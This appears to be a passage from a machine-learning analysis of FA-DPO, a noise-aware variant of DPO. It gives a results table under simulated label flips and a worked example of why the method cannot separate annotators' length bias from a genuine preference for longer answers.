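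| Labels flipped | DPO accuracy | FA-DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | FA-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 68.5% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 56.4% | 66.9% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 71.0% | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |

FA-DPO's accuracy barely changes with the number of flipped labels, which is impressive but partly reflects how the test works. The simulation flips a pair's label whenever the calculated probability of a flip exceeds 0.8, so pairs with the same features are either all flipped or all left alone. Real annotators are much less predictable. On the original labels, where any mistakes were the annotators' own, the model trained with FA-DPO ranked pairs more accurately than the one trained with DPO but did not write better answers.

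The theory also doesn't show that FA-DPO can learn the true preferences and the flip probabilities together from the same labels, which is the hardest part. One theorem shows that it learns the true preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and another shows that it learns the flip probabilities if the policy already matches the true preferences.

FA-DPO can't distinguish an annotator's bias from a real preference for the same feature. Its length features measure the size of the length difference but not which response is longer. So the estimated chance of a mistake is the same whether the label favors the longer response or the shorter one, but annotators with a length bias make mistakes in only one direction.

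In the earlier example of hurried annotators, 60% of careful readers prefer the shorter answer, but only 42% of the recorded labels favor it. Let p be the true share that prefers the shorter answer. If all these pairs have the same features, FA-DPO looks for values that satisfy

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 0.42.

A true share of 42% with no labeling mistakes fits the recorded labels exactly. The correct share of 60% also fits, but only if 90% of the labels were flipped. The actual error rate is 18%, and using it in the formula gives a share of 37.5%, which is further from 60% than the recorded 42%.

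Adding a feature that indicates which response is longer would let FA-DPO describe the bias correctly. But a real preference for longer answers, with no labeling mistakes, would fit the labels equally well, so the labels alone could not show which explanation is right.

A small number of new labels could reveal that the original labels wrongly favor longer answers. If careful annotators relabeled 100 of these pairs, they would favor the shorter answer in about 60, compared with about 42 in the original data. The pairs would have to be chosen at random, because RLTHF would mostly choose pairs with low gaps and so miss the wrong labels.
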